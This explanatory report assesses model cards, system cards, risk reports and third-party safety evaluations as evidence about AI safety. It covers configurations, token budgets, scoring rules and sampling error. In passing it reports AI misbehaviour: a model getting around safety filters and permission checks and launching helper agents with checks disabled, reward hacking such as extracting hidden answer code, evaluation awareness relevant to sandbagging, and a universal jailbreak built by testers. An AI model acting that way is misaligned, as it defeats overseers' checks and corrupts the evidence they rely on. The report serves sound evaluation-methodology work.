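# Model cards, system cards and third-party safety tests: how good is each as evidence?

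## What are model cards, system cards and third-party safety tests?

Model cards, system cards and third-party safety tests are the main public sources of evidence on the safety of AI models. A model card is a document in which a developer describes one model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card describes a model together with its safeguards and tools, and developers usually publish it at release along with safety test results. Third-party tests come from organizations other than the developer, such as nonprofits and government institutes.

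A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training on text. It has no readable specification, so people find out what it will do by running it. Claims about its safety therefore rest largely on tests, and the strength of that evidence depends on who ran the tests, which version they tested, and how much they could see.

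### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that shows how a model performs under different conditions, as datasheets do for electronic components. Mitchell and colleagues were responding to failures that came to light only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers of these systems had little documentation to warn them about such errors.

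Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its distinctive feature is that the developer reports how well the model works for each relevant group, and then for combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. To show why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people. But it had hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory.

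Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. The template suits these programs, which each do one narrow job, much better than it suits a general-purpose chatbot. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the template has no instruction to link each tested ability to a benchmark and a way of prompting, and no dedicated place for safety tests.

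A developer can also follow the template and disclose little. Mitchell and colleagues accepted from the start that companies might be unable to describe their training data. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives an example from Meta. The company's card for its LLaMA model listed training data by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta described only a new mix of publicly available data.

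### From the model to the system

Model cards had a second weakness, which grew as companies built products around their models. The same model can behave differently in different products. Meta made this argument in a February 2022 text that NTIA quotes. An image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier would describe neither use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Both companies wanted to document the whole system.

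A product can contain several models, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did when it was released in August 2025. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller models as a fallback. The tests in OpenAI's system card focused on particular models within that system.

One model can be released as two products with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two releases with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, with filters that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to it. A model's behaviour also depends on its written instructions. Anthropic's website adds safety instructions to every conversation,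 and in Anthropic's tests on the site, these improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anyone who builds on the model without those instructions gets different behaviour.

This report therefore uses the word "configuration" for the exact thing tested: model version, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and standing instructions. Even a careful card can be unclear about which configuration was tested. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the card's summary as having "more permissive safeguards", but ten pages later, when explaining its choice of test subject, describes it as having none, which is a different configuration.

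Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company Red Hat, found that Meta had published 22 system cards, mostly plain-language explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for long technical documents about a new model and its safety tests. Google mostly publishes "model cards", and Microsoft's equivalent is the "Transparency Note". Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and has little in common, in length or contents, with what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The passage where the developer defines what it tested is a better guide to a document than its title.

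### Risk reports and safety frameworks

Developers use system cards mostly to report how one release performed, and risk reports to argue for a conclusion about danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment of a kind it has not noticed is very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report covers unreleased models and Anthropic's internal use of models, which a document tied to a product launch can easily leave out. The public version is partly redacted.

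A safety framework is the standing policy behind both documents. In it, a company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and commits to certain tests and precautions. Anthropic has two: its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, and a compliance framework for laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Reports written under a framework give the company's judgement of whether a model has reached the thresholds. For instance, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, which means it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged that the model falls short of CB-2, at which it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic based these judgements on many tests, and says it holds the one about CB-2 with some uncertainty.

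### Benchmarks, evaluations and assessments

Third parties produce evidence through benchmarks, evaluations and assessments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers apply in the same way to many models. An evaluation is any planned test of a model, and may use benchmarks, one-off tasks or human experts. An assessment is a wider judgement of whether the evidence supports a safety claim.

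In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested an Anthropic model and reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days to learn how much the model might speed up AI research. It stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold or tried to judge the model's alignment. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the argument, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

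An assessment can reach conclusions that aren't in any score. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Third-party evidence also differs in whether it depends on access granted by the developer. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. A developer can also refuse access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the company had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

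The rest comes from benchmarks that outsiders run on the public model, which requires only an ordinary account. Stanford's HELM project is one example. The AI Research Center notes that HELM publishes its prompts, the model versions and a record of individual answers, so that others can trace how a score was produced. Developers also often run outsiders' benchmarks in-house, and those scores are first-party results even though someone else created the benchmark.

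| Source | Author | Object tested or described | Timing | Access | Purpose | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | One model | At release | Full | Tell users what the model is for and where it fails | Whether the card is complete; scores, if model and test data are public |
| System card | Developer | Model with safeguards and tools, often in several configurations | Tests before release, publication at release | Full, including versions without safeguards | Report the tests behind a release | Consistency of the text; public benchmarks, on the public version only |
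| Risk report | Developer | Several models, including unreleased ones, and their internal use | At intervals | Full | Argue that risk is at a stated level | Whether the conclusion follows from the unredacted evidence |
| Assessment or evaluation with granted access | Outside body | A pre-release version, or the developer's own argument | Before or after release | Whatever the developer grants | Test or challenge a claim | The stated terms and methods; rarely the underlying data |
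| Benchmark on the public model | Outside body | The model as customers get it | After release | Same as any customer | Compare rival models | Most of it, if the tester publishes tasks and answers |

### What each side alone can report

Only the developer knows what went into training, and it may disclose little. Anthropic describes the data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The developer also has "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards and so better show what the model could do if misused. Outsiders can test these versions only if the developer provides them. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation on a test of running an online influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive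 because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

A third area is internal use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work and found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with those checks disabled. It says these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The admission is useful and the public has no other source for it, but readers can't check the percentage or learn what the monitoring missed.

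Outside testers can run the same test on rival models under the same conditions. Anthropic ran some tests on competitors' models itself, but took most of the competitor figures in its card from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards. Differences between the scores in such a table can therefore come from different prompts and tools as well as from the models. A developer could pay for access to its rivals' models and test them all in the same way, but it would still have a product to sell. An outside tester should have no stake in the release, though it may be less independent when the developer controls its access.

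### The public record on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are again the same model, with strong safeguards on the public version. The post has a short section on safety. The following sources give more detail.

- The system card, which Anthropic published with the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through it section by section. In one biology trial, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. No report from these trials has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
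- An evaluation by METR (2026), which also appears in the system card. METR recorded its observations on September 23, using an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.
- A broader METR assessment of how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, which covers the same snapshot and draws on much more internal information. Mowshowitz gives its central estimate as a factor of about 1.9, and disputes Anthropic's decision that the model has not crossed its threshold for automated research.
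- Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which have their own section in the system card, two months after the report that Anthropic had left the institute out.
- The August risk report and METR's two reviews of it. These predate the model, and the system card updates the risk report's section on alignment.

Every item on this list comes from Anthropic or depended on information or access that Anthropic provided. Organisations can run benchmarks on Fable 5.2 without permission, but they have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

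Outsiders can also read the documents critically without running tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked at one figure in the system card. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural tests that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and let that shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

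A measured result is a score that a tester computed from runs of the named test on the named configuration. An estimated result is inferred from other evidence, for a test or configuration that nobody ran in full. METR's score is a measured result for the September snapshot, but it becomes an estimate when a reader applies it to the model that Anthropic released in November.

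## What must a report state before its result can be weighed?

A test score is hard to weigh until a reader knows which claim the tester wants it to support. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had GPT-5.5, then a new OpenAI model, attack a simulated company network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best model on that test had succeeded in three.

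One success is enough to show that GPT-5.5 can do it. But the result is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is the weaker of the two, because two models that each succeed a fifth of the time would differ by at least that much in about 40% of such comparisons. The result also shows little about whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a real attacker, because AISI had both a launch version of the model and a version that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its account of the test which one succeeded.

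### Three kinds of claim

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's advice to outside testers, sorts claims into three kinds: what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance, how systems compare under equal conditions, and how well safeguards withstand attack. Each kind needs a different harness, the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and retries.

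For a claim about capability, OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build. The setup matters on long tasks, for example, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary so that the model can continue. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks with compaction than without it. A tester whose harness lacked compaction might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

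Testers can also overdo elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. If they adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain questions, then report results on those same questions, the score will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. As a starting point, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the score.

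A claim that one system beats another requires testing both with the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness, so that any difference in scores comes from the systems. When METR, the nonprofit evaluator, enlarged its task set and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another. OpenAI suggests its own coding tool, Codex, as one option for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI built it around its own models, which makes it a questionable choice for a neutral comparison. The International Network wants identical scoring in every case but accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

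To test safeguards, a tester needs the harness that an attacker would build. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got forbidden content out of the model across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that kept the pattern going across conversation turns. If they had tried only simple prompts, their conclusion would have had to be much narrower. OpenAI adds that testers can also overstate a danger by giving the simulated attacker too large a budget.

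OpenAI leaves out claims about what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it or pushing it to its limits. A footnote in the playbook explains that more work is needed on how harnesses affect tests of misalignment. This is a large gap, since many of the most important safety claims are of this kind. Some of them are also comparisons. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports on its *Scheming research* page that it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its baseline models. A reader who doesn't know how risky the baselines are can't tell how risky GPT-5.6 Sol is.

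### The configuration

A low score on dangerous tasks can mean that the model couldn't do them, or that it could but refused. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, therefore argued that companies should publish results from before and after adding safeguards. They illustrated this with four models from 2024. As outsiders, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions too innocuous to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

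OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. The knowledge test alone would not have separated GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance test alone would not have separated o1 from Gemini. The difference between o1 and Gemini would matter if someone bypassed the refusals, because o1 would then give more useful help.

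Outside testers now sometimes get two versions of a model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, two checkpoints each (saved states of the model from its training), one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber experts used the first and switched to the second when the first refused a request. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but the result then describes two checkpoints used together, a combination no customer can use. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version.

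Developers also carry results over from one configuration to another. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could change the risk. The carried-over figures are estimates for Pro, though they may well be close.

Even the exact model name may not identify the version tested, because companies that host the same model can make it noticeably weaker by running it at lower numerical precision or allowing it less text. The International Network advises testers to record the provider and, before the full run, to try a few questions and compare the results with the developer's published scores.

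### The budget

Models read and write text in tokens, short fragments of words, and most tests stop a model after a set number of them. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the token limit on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. The 59% is the best case, and OpenAI doesn't give the scores before and after the improvement. OpenAI rightly concludes that a score still rising when the model reaches the token limit is a lower bound on what it can do.

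UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives fuller evidence by plotting models' success at many token budgets. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own short cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to get through one of its simulated networks, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

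The token budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is an estimate of the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a small budget understates the difference between them. AISI found that over the past year the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

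More computation does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

A report of a high-budget score should state how many tokens and answers the model was allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and let them submit up to 999 answers. Those conditions are realistic for an attacker who can try a password or an exploit as often as he likes, but not for a doctor's assistant, whose first answer may be the only one that counts.

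A tester can make budgets easier to interpret by reporting the cost of each success, because an attacker who can afford to keep trying may succeed even when the success rate is low. The security company Irregular reported this cost for GPT-5.5. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the model's average success rate was 26%, against 9% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI reports that the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

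### The scoring rule

The same performance can produce very different scores depending on how many attempts the test allows. In OpenAI's network tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios (93%). A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a scenario would pass it 81% of the time, because its chance of failing all 16 attempts is about 19% (0.9^16). On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with a single attempt, which is probably the figure an employer cares about, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough, which is the figure that matters to an attacker.

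Small scoring adjustments can reverse a ranking. Long answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, so OpenAI now deducts points for length. GPT-5.1 has the highest score of the five models in OpenAI's table before the deduction (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). OpenAI publishes both figures and the formula, so readers can judge whether the deduction is fair.

Automatic graders make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Developers have a strong reason to investigate errors that make their models look worse, as this one did, but less reason to question a high score. The International Network and Canada's guidance, both described below, therefore recommend that people check a sample of the automatic grades.

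### Cheating, refusals and faulty tasks

Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting the test, for example by finding a file that contains the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI cites, the first results pointed to a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

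METR explains its review procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and staff readers to flag suspicious runs. Several people then decide on the flagged runs. By default, METR counts a cheating run as a failure, which is defensible but probably a little harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

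With GPT-5.6 Sol the choice mattered far more. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
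| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. If METR had published only the first row, which uses its usual method, readers would not have known how fragile that figure was.

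If refusals count as wrong answers, a model's score understates what it knows. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. On the questions they did answer, they outscored the new model SecureBio was testing. Dropping refusals from the score isn't quite right either, because each model is then scored on different questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

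Contamination means that a model has already seen the questions or answers, either in its training data or while browsing during the test. The best protection is to keep the questions private. The US standards agency, NIST, is starting a programme along these lines, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Some tasks are broken because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong, and OpenAI considers this common enough that testers should always check for it. When the questions are private, fewer outsiders can spot these mistakes.

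### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 with an incentive to do badly, since a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the runs with this incentive, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it took the situation for a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs without the incentive. In some, it described the test as a "sandbagging/deception eval". The score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the model may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

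The 52% applies to one condition of one test, though it is easy to misquote as a general fact about GPT-5.5. Across all of Apollo's samples, OpenAI reports 22.1%, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. The news site Forkast later reported 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three figures for GPT-5.5 may be correct, since they can come from different runs or checkpoints. But the fall to 16% is 27 percentage points if measured from 43% and only about 6 if measured from 22.1%, so a report needs to state what it counted.

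These percentages include only awareness that the model put into words. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without showing it in the text, and considers measuring such silent awareness an open problem. A statement that a test did not work can be more useful to a reader than a clean score. For example, Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo gave test awareness as a reason why it could not properly evaluate Claude Opus 4.6's alignment.

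### Sampling error

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 50 runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is 5.8%. So a model that misbehaves about once in 17 runs would still produce 50 clean runs one time in 20. With 300 clean runs, the corresponding rate falls to 1.0%. This rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Few tests are anywhere near that size, and in a product with millions of users, a rate of one in 10,000 means many incidents.

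Even these limits assume that the runs are independent and typical of the situations that matter. Although three hundred runs of one scenario provide a lot of evidence about it, they provide very little about any other.

A percentage score is also hard to weigh without a confidence interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. If a rival gets 87, the two intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the rival is better.

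When both models answered the same questions, a tester can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In the example, the rival at best got the same 83 right plus four more. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as four to none one time in eight, so even then the evidence is weak. OpenAI used this method, called McNemar's test, in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant. The model's score for avoiding sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806, which OpenAI marked as statistically significant. Its score for avoiding hateful content fell further, from 0.904 to 0.827, but that change was not significant. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which changes are significant, because the test depends on the number of prompts and how many the two models handled differently.

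UK AISI reports wide margins of error for GPT-5.5's scores. The model scored 90.5%, give or take 12.9 points, which would put the top of the range at 103%. The usual formula for these margins is unreliable near 100% when there are few tasks, and the figures are consistent with a set of only 21. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%, give or take 19.8 points, on the same tasks. AISI therefore called GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its narrow cyber tasks, but within the margin of error. In February 2026, before these tests came out, NIST proposed statistical models that in many cases give more precise margins, and tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

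### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups have turned requirements like these into checklists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

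The most demanding criteria are about interpretation. Developers should state what result would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before they ran the test. A developer who hasn't decided in advance can see the score and then decide that it isn't alarming. In one of STREAM's example answers, the developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has this skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work.

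NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is broader. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. Its voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network built its July 2026 guidance on this draft and added detail for outside testers, especially on elicitation. The table compares the Network's guidance with the other lists.

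| Should the report give ... | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM | International Network | ISED (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose or claim | Yes | Yes, with the threat in question | Yes | Yes, with the context of use |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only under general settings |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | No separate item | Reasoning effort and number of trials | No separate item |
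| Margin of error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human or other baseline | No | Yes, or a reason for its absence | For some purposes | No |
| Checks for cheating and test awareness | Yes | No separate item | Yes | No |
| Results that would change the conclusion | No | Yes | No | No |
| The tester's conflicts of interest | No | No | No | Yes |

The gaps partly reflect the kind of test each group had in mind. STREAM is for sets of questions, where a model has fewer chances to cheat than when it works for hours with tools. OpenAI had that longer work in mind, and its list is the best on budgets and cheating. But it omits sampling error, which is strange for advice on trustworthy testing. Only ISED asks testers to disclose their relationship with the developer. A careful reader would want a report to cover all eight rows.

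Governments have not agreed on a standard report format. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the International Network reports that its members find report templates useful, but that participants in its 2025 discussions could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. They also left open how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities.

### Full documentation and sound testing

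A developer could satisfy every row of that table and still have run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", so long as outsiders have enough information to notice. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, thoroughly documents a measurement that didn't work. It includes three estimates with their intervals, examples of the cheating, and a plain statement that none of the numbers is robust. Readers learn why the measurement failed, but little about the model's time horizon.

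A test can also be sound when few of its details are public. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is strong evidence that the safeguards it tested could be bypassed, but publishing the attack pattern would give it to attackers. ISED recommends that testers withhold such methods from the public and share them securely with the developer or a government institute. Test questions about weapons need similar care, as do test sets that might leak into training data.

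Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. This is only a partial remedy, because readers then depend on the competence and independence of whoever signed the statement.

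## How reliable are the results developers publish about their own models?

Developers seldom publish enough detail for an outsider to repeat their tests. Where outsiders have repeated them anyway, the scores have mostly held up, but nearly all of that evidence is about what models can do rather than about safety. With safety results, the more common problem seems to be emphasis, because the developer decides which findings go in the summary and which appear only deep in the full report.

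### Missing settings

In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues audited 101,955 published results (the abstract gives 101,843) for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and checked whether each record included the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for only the maximum number of tokens and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps, they also looked for the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.

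At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agentic result came with a plan or limits. The check was lenient, since it did not require the random seed or the hardware.

Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. In these, developers had reported 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that missing settings are a worse problem when developers report on their own models.

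The way the data were collected probably exaggerates this difference. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database behind the audit. Contributors can convert the logs of three common testing programs, which record many settings automatically, or copy scores from papers and leaderboards. They leave a field blank if they don't know the setting. An outsider who uses one of those programs is therefore credited with reporting settings without having to write them down, while a developer who states settings in a footnote is credited only if whoever copies the score also copies the footnote.

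The zero for developers looks suspicious. It covers two settings for each of 180 pairs, so it means that in effect no developer ever disclosed either setting, yet some do. DeepSeek, for instance, gave both in its 2025 paper on the R1 model. A fair comparison would use only results that entered the database by the same route. Until someone makes one, the safest reading is that developers and outsiders both document their tests badly, since even the outsiders left five-sixths of the fields empty.

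Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, or three of 28 fields, but developers deserve little of the blame. Most of the other fields come from descriptions that a separate program generates. The program has covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark doesn't have a description yet. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description score 93% for documentation and the rest score 11%.

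### When several parties report the same test

Most published scores can't be compared with a score from anyone else, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had a score from only one party. More organisations report results for the best-known models. Nineteen had reported results for GPT-5, and 87% of those results came from third parties.

When several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, their highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the scale apart in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Some of these disagreements appear to be between outsiders, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the website LLM Stats lists 84.7% for GPT-5, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports 98.9%. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported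 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

Honest testers can also get very different results for the same model. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one test and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The scores differed because the testers used different harnesses (the software that runs and scores a test).

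The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. On a test of 30 questions, a difference of two answers changes the score by 6.7 points, which is enough to trigger the flag. A three-point difference on a test of 10,000 questions is almost certainly real, but it falls below the threshold. And because Reuel and colleagues compare the highest score with the lowest, a model is more likely to be flagged if more organisations test it.

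The rate of disagreement also depends heavily on which results are counted. The tool flags a disagreement in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter. On MMLU-Pro, it flags six of the 166 models that have results from at least two organisations.

Results that only the developer has reported are most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). But these figures cover only benchmarks that reached the database. Many of the safety tests in a system card are the developer's own, and nobody else can report a score on them.

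### Claims in model cards

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment by how well the documents supported them. 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

The sample combines 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, with 24 reports from HELM, the outside testing project at Stanford, so these figures don't describe developers alone. The number of safety claims may also be small. Both percentages are possible with as few as 57 claims, and the 95% interval around the 26.3% would then run from about 17% to 39%. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader has no way to tell whether it is.

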